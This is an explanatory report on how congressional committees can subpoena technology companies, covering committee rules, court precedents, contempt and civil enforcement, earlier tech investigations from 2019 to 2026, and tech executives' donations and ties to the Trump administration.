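# Possible congressional subpoenas of Trump-aligned tech executives after the 2026 midterms

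## How Congress can compel a company to hand over documents and testimony

Democrats won the House and Senate in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. They will take control on 3 January 2027 and can then issue subpoenas. Leading Democrats have said they will subpoena technology companies and executives who worked with, gave money to or advised President Donald Trump. They want internal documents on artificial intelligence and data centers. The new majority has issued no subpoenas as of 6 December 2026.

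A subpoena is a legally binding order from a congressional committee to produce documents or to testify. Committees usually start with a letter of inquiry, which the recipient may legally ignore, or an invitation to a transcribed interview, a recorded private session that is usually voluntary. The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes such informal requests as the larger and less visible part of most investigations. Recipients comply largely because a subpoena may follow. Whether a subpoena works depends on who is willing to enforce it, and it is difficult to find someone willing when the company is on good terms with the sitting president.

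### Who can issue a subpoena

The Constitution does not mention investigations. The Supreme Court has long treated the power to investigate, and to force answers, as part of the power to legislate. Each chamber holds that power separately and has delegated it to its committees. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) shows how differently the two chambers have done so. Most House committees let the chair authorize a subpoena alone, often after telling or consulting the ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party. Most Senate committees require the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. These are the rules of some committees whose work touches technology companies:

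| Committee | Who can authorize a subpoena |
|---|---|
| House Oversight and Government Reform | The chair alone |
| House Judiciary | The chair, after consulting the ranking member at least a day ahead, except in an emergency |
| House Energy and Commerce | The chair, after notifying the ranking member, with 72 hours' consultation where practicable |
| House Armed Services | A majority vote |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | The chair alone, normally 72 hours after notice to the ranking member |
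| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | The chair, if the ranking member approves or does not object within 72 hours; otherwise a committee vote |
| Senate Judiciary | The chair with the ranking member's agreement, or a committee vote |
| Senate Armed Services | A majority of the committee's members |

Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of Senate Commerce, sought the power to issue subpoenas alone in 2025, according to the law firm Covington's guide *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025). The committee's published rule still lets the ranking member object. On most Senate committees, though, an objection only forces a vote. Once Republicans hold the ranking seats in January, a Democratic chair can override their objections if the committee's Democrats vote together.

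All of these rules belong to the Congress that ends on 3 January. Committees must adopt rules in each new Congress, typically in its first months, and they tend to keep most of the old ones. A chamber can authorize subpoenas sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025) records that in January 2025 the House authorized its Judiciary chair to issue certain subpoenas before that committee had adopted any rules.

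The minority party cannot compel a company to hand over documents or testimony, because a committee acts through its chair or by majority vote and the majority party controls both. Individual members can investigate whatever they like, but companies can refuse their requests. A statute, 5 U.S.C. 2954, lets seven members of House Oversight or five of Senate Homeland Security request information without the chair's support, but only from federal agencies, so Democrats could not use it to get files from a company in 2025 and 2026.

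### What the courts require of a subpoena

*Congressional Subpoenas*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight (Armstrong, Hariharan and colleagues, 2026), lists five conditions that a committee's demands must meet. The committee must follow its own rules, describe clearly what it wants, allow reasonable time, pursue a valid legislative purpose, and ask for no more than it reasonably needs for that purpose.

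The leading case on legislative purpose, *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), also involved a private citizen with a connection to the government. A Senate committee was investigating why the attorney general had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome oil-lease scandal, and it wanted testimony from his brother. A lower court sided with the brother, reasoning that the senators meant to put the attorney general on trial. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that Congress could legislate on how the Justice Department was run and that judges should presume legislation was the real object.

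Thirty years later, *Watkins v. United States* (1957) set limits on Congress's power to compel testimony. The Court threw out the contempt conviction of a union organizer who had refused to name former Communists, because the committee had never made clear to him how its questions related to its inquiry. If a witness objects that a question lacks this kind of relevance, which lawyers call pertinency, the committee must explain the connection. The Court added that Congress has no general authority to "expose for the sake of exposure." In *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), it upheld the conviction of a teacher who had refused to answer similar questions, finding that the committee's need outweighed his First Amendment interests. It also warned that Congress may not take over work that belongs exclusively to the courts or the executive.

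These cases offer a technology company less protection than the language of *Watkins* suggests. Congress can plainly legislate on federal contracts, AI rules and power for data centers, and hostile remarks by committee members do not change that. Arnold & Porter's *Congressional Witnesses Must Appear to Invoke the Fifth* (2026) reports that when Ralph de la Torre, the former chief executive of the hospital company Steward Health Care, argued that a Senate hearing was meant to humiliate him, a court answered that members' motives do not affect an inquiry's legitimacy. The objection that a subpoena is too broad is also weak, because in *McPhaul v. United States* (1960) the Supreme Court accepted a demand for all of an organization's records, correspondence and memoranda on a stated subject.

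A company would have a stronger case for refusing if a committee asked about political beliefs or the reasons for a donation. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court ruled for a witness by reading a committee's authority over "lobbying activities" narrowly, partly to avoid a First Amendment conflict. But the Court has never struck down a congressional subpoena on First Amendment grounds alone.

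The Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination protects people far more than companies. A corporation has little basis for claiming the right over its files. An executive can decline to answer particular questions, but he has to appear and claim the right there; de la Torre also lost on that point. Congress can override an individual's silence by obtaining a court order that compels testimony and bars prosecutors from using it. Seeking the order requires a vote by a majority of the chamber or two-thirds of the committee.

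### Why a company cannot simply sue the committee

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which shields members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, largely prevents a company from suing to block a congressional subpoena before it has to decide whether to comply. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), a Senate subcommittee had demanded an antiwar group's records from its bank, and the group sued to stop it. The Supreme Court held that the senators were immune and said Congress's power to inquire is as "penetrating and far-reaching" as its power to legislate. A company that objects to a subpoena therefore usually has to refuse, risk contempt, and raise its objections when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena.

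There is a way around this for somebody else. A person whose records sit with a third party can sue that third party, leaving the committee out of the case. Trump did so in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), when House committees subpoenaed his banks and his accounting firm for personal financial records. The Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the lower courts with four things to weigh when a committee seeks a president's personal papers:

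- whether the legislative purpose warrants involving the president, or whether other sources could supply the information;
- whether the subpoena is any broader than the purpose reasonably requires;
- how detailed and substantial the committee's evidence of its purpose is;
- how heavy a burden the subpoena places on the president, given that it comes from a rival branch with political incentives.

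The Congressional Research Service reads these as specific to presidential records, and nothing in the opinion suggests that the Court meant to change the rules for everyone else. A company's own emails about a government contract would fall under the more lenient standard of *McGrain*. *Mazars* matters to companies chiefly as a model for a lawsuit. If Trump or his administration wanted to keep a company from complying, they would sue the company, and Gibson Dunn's *DOJ's Office of Legal Counsel Memo on Executive Privilege* (2026) advises businesses to prepare for such a suit.

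### Lawyers' advice and trade secrets

A company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from an opponent in court, but it is less certain that it can withhold them from Congress. Attorney-client privilege comes from the common law, which judges developed, and committees have long maintained that judge-made rules cannot limit a power that comes from the Constitution. The House in particular considers itself free to accept or reject each claim after weighing its need for the material against the harm of disclosure. In practice, committees routinely accept such claims, as King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege* (2026) notes.

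Two court decisions have strengthened the companies' side. The *Mazars* opinion remarked that recipients of subpoenas "have long been understood to retain common law and constitutional privileges." In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service doubted that the remark created a legal duty and suggested that it might only describe committees' habits. In July, *United States v. Navarro* (Millett, 2026) repeated the point in a unanimous ruling by a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, on the appeal of Peter Navarro, a Trump adviser convicted of contempt of Congress. *DC Circuit Undercuts Congress's Subpoena Power* (Loeb, Manners-Weber and Mather, 2026) argues that this gives the *Mazars* remark fresh weight. It probably does, but Navarro's appeal turned on executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep certain communications confidential, and a later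 court could treat the passage on lawyers' papers as an aside. The ruling is firmer on executive privilege itself, which only the president or someone he authorizes can invoke, so a company cannot do so on its own. Whether the privilege can cover a president's talks with private advisers is a separate dispute that the Justice Department opened in August 2026.

Trade secrets have even less protection. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, and companies sometimes cite it to committees. The Congressional Research Service found no sign in the act's history that lawmakers meant it to apply to Congress. Courts have also held that a law against public disclosure does not justify withholding documents from a committee, because giving them to a committee does not count as publication. A company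 can still bargain by offering redacted copies or asking the committee to inspect sensitive files privately, an arrangement that Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Information in Congressional Investigations* describes. A company that is willing to cooperate but worried about breaching a confidentiality duty may ask for a "friendly subpoena," which gives it legal cover to hand the material over.

### Criminal contempt

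Contempt of Congress is a chamber's finding that a person unlawfully defied its subpoena. Under 2 U.S.C. 192, a willful refusal is a misdemeanor that carries a fine and one to 12 months in jail. "Willful" means only deliberate, so someone who refuses because he sincerely believes the law excuses him is still guilty. The D.C. Circuit set this rule in 1961 and applied it again to Navarro.

Under 2 U.S.C. 194, the committee reports the refusal to its chamber, the chamber votes, and the Speaker of the House or the president of the Senate certifies the facts to a US attorney, a federal prosecutor, who then has a "duty" to take the matter to a grand jury. The text does not expressly require a vote of the full chamber, although practice and at least one court decision suggest that one is needed. Senator Rand Paul tested this requirement in the summer of 2026, when his committee referred Anthony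 Fauci, the former government infectious-disease official, to the Justice Department without a full Senate vote. Covington's *Fauci Contempt Vote Underscores Renewed Stakes of Congressional Testimony* (2026) treats the surrounding legal questions as unsettled.

Although the contempt statute uses the word "duty," the Justice Department has repeatedly maintained that it can decide whether to prosecute. In 2024 the House referred Attorney General Merrick Garland for contempt, and his own department declined to prosecute him. If a Democratic chamber referred a Trump-aligned executive in 2027, Trump's Justice Department would make that decision. Armstrong and colleagues consider the criminal route largely ineffective whenever the administration sides with the person refusing to comply.

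Prosecution for criminal contempt is slow even when prosecutors are willing, and a conviction punishes a refusal without forcing the witness to hand over documents. The House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021 subpoenaed Navarro in 2022. A jury convicted him in 2023, he began a four-month sentence in March 2024, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction on 21 July 2026, after the Trump administration had stopped defending it. The committee had dissolved before the trial began, without getting his documents.

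### Civil suits

A chamber that wants the documents themselves can ask a federal judge to order the recipient to comply with the subpoena. Anyone who defies that order is in contempt of court, and the judge can enforce the order without help from the Justice Department.

A statute, 28 U.S.C. 1365, lets the Senate sue in the federal district court in Washington to enforce its subpoenas. The full Senate must first pass a resolution directing its lawyers to sue. The statute covers private companies but excludes executive branch officials who act in their official capacity and assert a governmental privilege. A tech executive who also held a government post might try to use that exclusion for records of his government work, but it would not cover the company's ordinary files.

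The House has no equivalent statute, so it authorizes its own lawsuits. It does this by a vote of the full House or through a panel of party leaders called the Bipartisan Legal Advisory Group, whose approval the House treats as equivalent. Courts have mostly accepted this practice, though it has been contested. When the House sued to obtain testimony from Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled that the House could not sue, and the full court reversed that ruling. The panel then dismissed the case on the ground that Congress had given a right to sue to the Senate and not to the House. The two sides settled before the full court could review the second ruling, which the court then vacated. The House therefore has a precedent that it has standing to sue, but no final answer on whether it also needs a statute. McGahn gave a transcribed interview in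 June 2021, more than two years after the subpoena.

De la Torre's case is closer to what a technology executive might face. The Senate's health committee subpoenaed him on 25 July 2024, and he did not appear. In September the committee approved a criminal referral and a civil suit, and the full Senate then voted unanimously to hold him in contempt. He sued the committee on 30 September. The court rejected his arguments nearly two years later, in the summer of 2026.

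### Inherent contempt, and what a pardon could undo

Each chamber can also punish defiance itself, through a power known as inherent contempt. The chamber votes to authorize an arrest, its sergeant at arms brings the person in, and members hear the charges and the defense. If they find against the witness, they can detain him until he complies, though not past the end of that Congress. *McGrain*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1927, began when the Senate used this power to have the attorney general's brother arrested in 1924. Neither chamber appears to have used it since the 1930s. The last trial took more than a week of the chamber's time, according to Roll Call's *Congress' Contemptuous Power* (2007). Sam Ervin, who chaired the Senate's Watergate committee, got some cooperation by threatening to use the power, but arresting a company's chief executive in 2027 would be a sharp break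 from modern practice.

A presidential pardon would affect the three routes differently. It could erase a conviction under section 192 or prevent a prosecution, because a president can pardon a federal offense before anyone brings charges. A criminal referral does not lapse when a Congress ends, and federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a case, so without a pardon, a Justice Department under a new president could prosecute a 2027 refusal in 2029. A pardon would not release a company from a judge's order to produce documents, because the order compels compliance rather than punishing a crime. Nobody has tested whether a pardon could free a witness whom a chamber was holding under inherent contempt.

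### An invented example

Suppose the chair of House Oversight writes to Norhaven Data, an imaginary developer of data centers, on 12 January 2027. The letter asks for the company's emails with the White House and the Energy Department about a site in Ohio by 26 January, and tells it to preserve its records. Norhaven can legally decline to send the emails because the letter is not a subpoena. But it could be prosecuted for lying in its reply or shredding the files, because making false statements to a committee's investigation and corruptly obstructing one are federal crimes even when no subpoena has been issued.

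The company sends copies of its public permit filings. By 16 February the committee has adopted its rules, and the chair signs a subpoena to Norhaven's chief executive, as keeper of the company's records, with a return date of 9 March. On that day the company's lawyers deliver some emails and withhold the rest, citing trade secrets, legal advice and the lack of a legislative purpose. Most real disputes end in the bargaining that follows, but this one does not. The committee votes to recommend contempt on 20 April, and the full House agrees on 18 May. The Speaker certifies the case to the US attorney, and in June the Justice Department declines to prosecute.

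The House sues on 22 June. In March 2028 a judge finds the subpoena valid and orders Norhaven to produce everything except its lawyers' advice. Norhaven appeals, and the appeals court suspends the order while it considers the case. The court has still not ruled when that Congress ends on 3 January 2029.

Some court decisions suggest that House subpoenas expire at that point. House rules have allowed a lawsuit to continue into the next Congress, and in recent practice the new House reissues the subpoena so that a judge does not dismiss the case as moot. A Democratic majority could do that, but a Republican majority could drop the matter after about 18 months of litigation, and Norhaven would not have to hand over its emails.

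In the Senate, if the Commerce chair wanted the same emails and the Republican ranking member objected within 72 hours, the committee would have to vote on the subpoena. The full Senate would then have to authorize any suit to enforce it. But a company would find a Senate subpoena harder to wait out than a House one. The Senate counts as a continuing body, and under section 1365 its case survives the end of a Congress if the Senate or the committee certifies that it still wants the documents.

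### A proposal to speed up enforcement

House Democrats have already drafted a remedy for some of these delays. Jamie Raskin of Maryland introduced the Protecting Our Democracy Act, *H.R. 8831* (2026), on 14 May. Its subpoena title would give both chambers and their committees an explicit right to sue, which would settle the question the McGahn case left open. Courts would have to expedite the suits, and Congress could ask for a three-judge court with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. A private party that willfully defied a subpoena would pay a penalty equal to its legal fees.

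The bill would also let a subpoena recipient withhold material only under a privilege that the Constitution or a federal statute requires, which appears to rule out ordinary claims of attorney-client privilege. The recipient would have to log each item it withheld, and would lose its objection if it failed to do so in time. Separately, if the president pardoned someone for contempt of Congress, the attorney general would have 30 days to give the judiciary committees the files on the case and the pardon.

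None of this is law. The bill expires with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, so Democrats would have to reintroduce it, and it would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

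## What earlier subpoenas obtained from technology companies, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, committees led by both parties have demanded internal records from the largest American technology companies. The companies produced large numbers of documents, usually after the deadline, but withheld some that the committees most wanted. No committee sued a company or voted to hold one in contempt in the cases below.

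### The House antitrust investigation, 2019 to 2020

The House Judiciary Committee collected more documents than any later investigation is known to have collected, without subpoenaing the companies. In June 2019 the committee, then under Democratic control, began investigating whether Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were abusing their market power. On 13 September it sent each company (for Google, its parent Alphabet) a letter of inquiry signed by senior members of both parties. The committee requested financial statements, lists of competitors and whatever the company had given antitrust agencies over the past decade. It also requested executives' communications about conduct that might harm competition and, except in Apple's case, about particular acquisitions, such as Facebook's purchase of Instagram. The deadline was 14 October.

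All four companies missed the deadline. The House Judiciary Committee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020), the majority staff's final report, describes nearly weekly calls with the companies about what the requests meant and how to narrow them. Seven weeks after the deadline, the committee set new dates and hinted that it might compel the companies to comply. They missed those dates too. On 9 June 2020, nine months after the first letters, staff sent a shorter list of requests in a last attempt to avoid subpoenas.

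The committee received 1,287,997 documents and communications, including 1,135,398 documents from Alphabet, 125,246 from Facebook, 24,299 from Amazon and 2,246 from Apple. These counts are a poor guide to what the committee learned. Its staff did not equate Alphabet's volume with quality, and Facebook produced about two-thirds of its documents in connection with continuing litigation. Apple's small set included senior executives' discussions of how to run the App Store.

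In one of the files, from 2012, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company "can likely always just buy any competitive startups." A 2018 memo by a Facebook economist, which the committee got through a follow-up request, described a market that tends to tip toward a single winner. Amazon called the outside merchants on its site "partners" in public but "internal competitors" in private. The committee's staff concluded that all four companies had abused their dominance. But the Technology Policy Institute's *Is There Evidence of Antitrust Harm*, which analyzed documents the committee released in July 2020, found signs of rapid growth and innovation rather than obvious misconduct.

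The four chief executives testified together for nearly six hours on 29 July 2020. The committee's leaders later called their answers "often evasive and non-responsive." The hearing let members publicly confront the executives with their own companies' files, but the report relied heavily on the files and on interviews with more than 240 people, including former employees and businesses that dealt with the platforms. Some other businesses refused to take part because they feared the platforms would retaliate.

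The companies mainly withheld documents they considered privileged and documents connected to antitrust agencies' ongoing investigations. The committee rejected both grounds but decided that too little time remained in that Congress to pursue the documents. In 2027, a company already under investigation or in litigation could make the same argument about ongoing proceedings, and a committee would again have at most two years to pursue the documents.

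The staff report recommended breaking up some lines of business and barring dominant platforms from favoring their own products. Members introduced a package of bills in 2021, and Congress passed two of the more modest ones in December 2022. One raised filing fees for the largest mergers, and the other let state attorneys general keep their antitrust suits in the courts where they filed them. Bills to force platforms to sell businesses or stop favoring their own products did not get a floor vote before that Congress ended.

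### The January 6 committee and social media, 2022

The House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol also began with voluntary requests, to more than a dozen social media platforms. On 13 January 2022 it subpoenaed Alphabet, Reddit, Twitter and Facebook's parent company, Meta. Amiri (2022) reported in *Twitter, Meta among social media giants subpoenaed by Jan. 6 panel* that lawmakers had found the companies' first responses inadequate. The new deadline was 27 January, according to Fortune (2022).

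The January 6 committee wanted records on election misinformation, domestic extremism and efforts to overturn the 2020 result. It also wanted any reviews the companies had done of their policies after the attack, and information on why YouTube and Twitter had suspended Trump (Hendrix, 2022, *January 6 Committee Issues Subpoenas to Social Media Platforms*).

None of the four companies publicly refused to comply. According to FX Empire, Meta said it was turning over documents on a schedule committee staff had requested, Google said it had been responding substantively, Reddit said it would keep working with the committee, and Twitter declined to comment. These statements are weak evidence of full compliance, since the committee had just complained about what the companies had sent. Carpenter (2022), in *The hot air behind Congress' social media subpoenas*, accepted that the committee had valid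 grounds for its demands but likened the subpoenas to political theater. The committee pursued some individuals much further, taking Navarro's refusal to a contempt vote, but it never sought such a vote against the four companies.

### Jim Jordan and Meta, 2022 to 2023

Republicans won the House in November 2022, and Jim Jordan of Ohio became chair of the Judiciary Committee in January 2023. He wanted to know whether the Biden administration had pushed platforms to remove lawful posts on subjects such as COVID-19. He had first asked Meta for documents in December 2022, while he was still the ranking member, but Meta had sent only material that was already public. House Democrats were in a similar position in August 2026. They sent OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August, but they could not make AI chief executives testify (Stanciuc 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI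 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

Jordan obtained more as chair of the House Judiciary Committee. He repeated his request on 6 February 2023, and four days later Meta sent 216 pages, none of which were internal communications about its dealings with the government. On 15 February he subpoenaed the chief executives of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft for documents by 23 March, according to CBS News' *House Judiciary Committee chair Jim Jordan subpoenas big tech CEOs*. Microsoft and Meta told reporters that they had already begun producing documents, Rappler reported.

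The dispute with Meta is the best documented of the five because Republican staff described it in a draft contempt report, the House Judiciary Committee's *Resolution Recommending That the House of Representatives Find Mark Zuckerberg in Contempt* (2023). The report presents the committee's side, but it includes dates and page counts. Meta handed over tens of thousands of pages of its exchanges with the executive branch. Jordan also wanted employees' internal discussions of the government's requests, and by 24 July Meta had produced fewer than 40 pages of these.

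Committee staff met Meta's lawyers 29 times between 1 March and 24 July. The staff narrowed the subpoena, accepted documents in installments and, at the lawyers' request, listed which internal files they wanted first. The lawyers then argued that Meta should not have to produce any internal documents involving its content moderators, because this would change its "business model." According to the committee, Meta did not claim that the files were privileged. The committee also interviewed nine current and former employees. Several confirmed that they had written to colleagues about the company's dealings with the government, which made it harder for Meta to suggest that there was little to find.

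The committee scheduled a contempt vote for 27 July. About two hours before the meeting, Jordan called it off, saying that Meta had produced more documents only after the committee announced its plans. He warned that contempt was "still on the table." Roll Call's *House panel backs away from Zuckerberg contempt vote* (2023) reports that a Meta spokesman disputed that the company had been withholding documents. He said it had delivered more than 53,000 pages, some of them internal, and had begun sharing documents before the subpoena. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Jordan published excerpts from the new internal files, which he said proved that Facebook had censored Americans under pressure from Biden.

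The threat worked even though a criminal referral would have gone to Biden's Justice Department, which had little reason to help Jordan prove his case against the administration. Meta's response suggests that the threat of a public contempt vote against a chief executive can make a company comply even when prosecution is unlikely. But Meta's internal files mostly concerned pressure it had received, and at worst would show that it had given in. A company whose emails showed it asking the White House for favors would have a stronger reason to risk the vote.

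### The Senate's child-safety hearing, January 2024

In November 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the chief executives of Discord, Snap and X, formerly Twitter, to testify at a hearing on the sexual exploitation of children online. Dick Durbin, the Democratic chair, and Lindsey Graham, the ranking Republican, announced the subpoenas together. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and TikTok's Shou Zi Chew agreed to appear without a subpoena.

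All five testified on 31 January 2024, and Zuckerberg apologized to families in the audience who said social media had harmed their children. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 that July, but the House did not vote on it before the Congress ended. Senators had introduced the bill in 2022, so it did not result from the hearing, though the hearing may have added to its support.

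### Alphabet's change of account, 2025

Jordan kept investigating content moderation after Trump returned to office. He sent Alphabet another subpoena on 6 March 2025, and on 23 September the company's lawyers wrote to the committee that the Biden administration had pressed the company over certain user posts. The lawyers called that pressure "unacceptable and wrong," according to the Washington Examiner's *Google vows to restore YouTube content creators banned over political speech*. The company also said YouTube would let creators return if it had banned them under COVID-19 and election rules no longer in effect, according to an Associated Press story carried by Cheddar.

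Democrats thought Alphabet had used its lawyers' letter to tell the new administration what it wanted to hear. In a letter to YouTube's chief executive, Raskin (2025) noted that committee staff had interviewed 20 Alphabet employees and that none had described coercion or undue pressure. The law on false statements to Congress covered those interviews, while the lawyers' letter was unsworn. Raskin added that within days of the lawyers' letter, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account.

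The two accounts conflict less than Raskin claimed. The lawyers wrote that officials had "pressed" the company, while the interviewers mostly asked whether officials had coerced or threatened it, and officials can press a company without threatening it. In several of the answers Raskin quoted, interviewees also said they could not recall, rather than denying it. Still, a statement that lawyers draft for a committee can reflect who holds power when they send it, so emails written during the events are better evidence than a company's later summary.

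### Foreign governments, AI companies and telephone records, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025 Jordan subpoenaed Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X for their communications with foreign governments about removing content, the House Judiciary Committee announced in *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025). He added Reddit in April and OpenAI in November.

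This investigation moved faster, and the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report based on the documents, *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), on 25 July, five months after the first subpoenas. The committee's second report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), followed in February and said the companies had since produced thousands of internal documents and communications with the European Commission, the European Union's executive body. These included emails in which Google staff wrote that they had no real choice about joining the Commission's supposedly voluntary forums, and a TikTok document that attributed changes in its worldwide rules mainly to European law. The documents establish that companies felt pressure and that at least one changed its global rules to comply. Republican staff went further and read them as proof of a censorship campaign.

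The companies had reasons to cooperate. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) explained that the subpoenas allowed companies to disclose documents without interference from foreign governments. Some of the subpoenas therefore worked much like "friendly subpoenas," and their quick results are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a subpoena for evidence against itself.

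These subpoenas also required the companies to keep producing new material. In March 2026, after reports that European officials had moved to an encrypted app with disappearing messages, Jordan reminded all ten recipients that the subpoenas were "continuing in nature." The House Judiciary Committee (2026) told TikTok that it had to preserve and produce even messages that a regulator had set to delete automatically. A Democratic committee could include the same terms in a 2027 subpoena, which would require a company to keep handing over new exchanges with the White House.

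In March 2025 Jordan also wrote to 16 companies about AI. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, the chipmaker Nvidia and the data-analysis company Palantir. He asked for all their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* called these demands subpoenas, but the committee's announcement described them as letters.

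House and Senate committees in the same Congress investigated Jack Smith, the special counsel who brought two criminal cases against Trump. Smith had subpoenaed members' telephone records, and the committees sought records about this directly from the telephone companies. Gibson Dunn cites these requests as an example of Congress turning to private businesses for information that the executive branch has denied it. Trump's administration had no obvious interest in protecting Smith, however, so the telephone companies were not caught between Congress and the White House, as a Trump-aligned company might be in 2027.

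### How the cases compare

| Investigation | How the committee asked | What it got | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust, 2019–2020 | Letters, then a threat of subpoenas | Nearly 1.3 million documents; testimony from four chief executives | 13 months from the letters to the report |
| January 6, 2022 | Letters, then subpoenas to four companies | Documents, by Meta's and Google's accounts | Two weeks to comply with the subpoenas |
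| Content moderation (Meta), 2022–2023 | Letters, a subpoena, then a threat of contempt | Tens of thousands of pages, but fewer than 40 internal ones until days before the planned vote | Five months from the subpoena to the canceled vote |
| Child safety, 2023–2024 | Subpoenas to three chief executives | Testimony from all three, and from two who came voluntarily | About ten weeks |
| Foreign censorship, 2025–2026 | Subpoenas to ten companies | Thousands of internal documents and communications | Five months to the first report |

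In all five cases the companies gave the committee at least part of what it wanted, by their own account or the committee's, without a contempt vote. That record makes subpoenas look more effective than they are, because a committee that accepts a partial answer has no reason to hold a vote. The antitrust committee gave up on getting the privileged files, and Jordan suspended his contempt threat before he could have confirmed that Meta had given him everything.

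Documents revealed more than public hearings did. The antitrust hearing drew evasive answers about messages that the committee already had, and the child-safety hearing is remembered more for an apology than for new facts. Private interviews were more useful than the hearings, particularly for learning which documents existed and who had written them. A committee that wants to know what a company told the White House would do better to get the emails before calling the chief executive.

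After the subpoenas, companies changed their practices more often than Congress passed new laws. The antitrust investigation contributed to two modest statutes. Jordan's content-moderation inquiry preceded YouTube's decision to readmit banned creators, but YouTube had already dropped the rules in question, and Trump's return to office gave it another reason to change course. This weak legislative record does not make the subpoenas invalid.

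Both parties have used these powers on the same companies. Alphabet and Meta received demands in all four House investigations in the table, two under Democrats and two under Republicans. The party out of power has objected to particular inquiries, as Raskin did when he called Jordan's a "desperate attempt" to prove a claim of coercion. But Republicans would have difficulty arguing that Congress shouldn't ask AI companies about their dealings with the White House, since Jordan asked Nvidia and Palantir about theirs in 2025.

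## Tech executives' ties to the administration and the unanswered letters, November 2024 to October 2026

Between Trump's election in November 2024 and the midterms two years later, technology companies donated to his inauguration and his building projects and promised investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Some also won contracts, merger approvals or government capital. Most of these dealings are public. Democrats want to know whether the gifts influenced the government's decisions, but during their two years in the minority they could only send letters, which companies were free to ignore.

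### Inauguration gifts, pledges and dinners

Corporate leaders greeted Trump's victory with "open checkbooks," Basu (2026) wrote four days before the midterms in the Axios article *Corporate America's Trump trap*. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to the committee that ran the January 2025 inauguration. Apple chief executive Tim Cook and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman each gave $1 million of their own money. The committee disclosed these gifts to the Federal Election Commission and reported raising about $239 million in total. Such gifts are legal, and large companies have helped pay for the inaugurations of presidents from both parties.

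The investment pledges were far larger. On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced at the White House that they would invest $500 billion in AI data centers over four years. At a White House dinner for tech executives on 4 September 2025, Trump asked his guests how much they were investing in the United States, and Zuckerberg answered at least $600 billion through 2028. Zuckerberg's figure is unenforceable, and a company can announce spending it had already planned. To learn whether a pledge was a concession to Trump, a committee would need the company's budgets from before the announcement and a record of what the company asked for at the time.

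*The Trump Transaction Tax* (DeHaven, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Trump-linked political committees and projects had taken in more than $800 million. Several chief executives and board members told the newspaper they believed their contributions and their access to Trump were linked. When a company's problem reaches Trump, he reportedly wants to know how much the company has given. His fundraiser, Meredith O'Rourke, does not work for the government but sometimes sits in on his meetings with executives. At fundraising dinners that cost $1 million a person, she reportedly writes down what Trump promises donors and passes the notes to White House officials.

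The executives' accounts are evidence of why companies gave, but they do not establish that Trump changed a decision because of a gift. O'Rourke's notes would be much better evidence of that if they match the newspaper's description. A committee could subpoena the notes from her as a private citizen, though the White House might claim executive privilege over what Trump said.

Companies also paid to end lawsuits Trump had brought. Meta agreed to pay $25 million in January 2025 and X about $10 million in February, both over the suspension of his accounts after the Capitol attack. YouTube settled for $24.5 million that September, and $22 million of that went to the White House ballroom. In July 2025 Paramount, the parent company of CBS, agreed to pay $16 million over the editing of an interview with Kamala Harris. It was then seeking federal approval to merge with Skydance, a film company run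 by David Ellison. Ellison's father, Larry, is a Trump ally who co-founded the software company Oracle. Regulators approved the merger later that month.

Paramount said the lawsuit was unrelated to the merger. Companies often settle weak lawsuits to avoid the cost of fighting them, so the payments prove little on their own. The most useful evidence would be the companies' own estimates of whether Trump could have won, but their lawyers probably wrote those, and the companies would claim attorney-client privilege.

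### The White House ballroom

Trump announced in July 2025 that private donors would pay for a new White House ballroom. He held a fundraising dinner on 15 October, and workers demolished the East Wing later that month to make room for the ballroom. The White House then named 37 donors without revealing how much any of them had given. *Meet all 37 White House ballroom donors funding the $400 million build* (Paoli, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and the family of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, among the donors. The contract for the project shields donors' identities. The government released the contract only after the advocacy group Public Citizen sued and a judge ordered disclosure, The Daily Beast reported.

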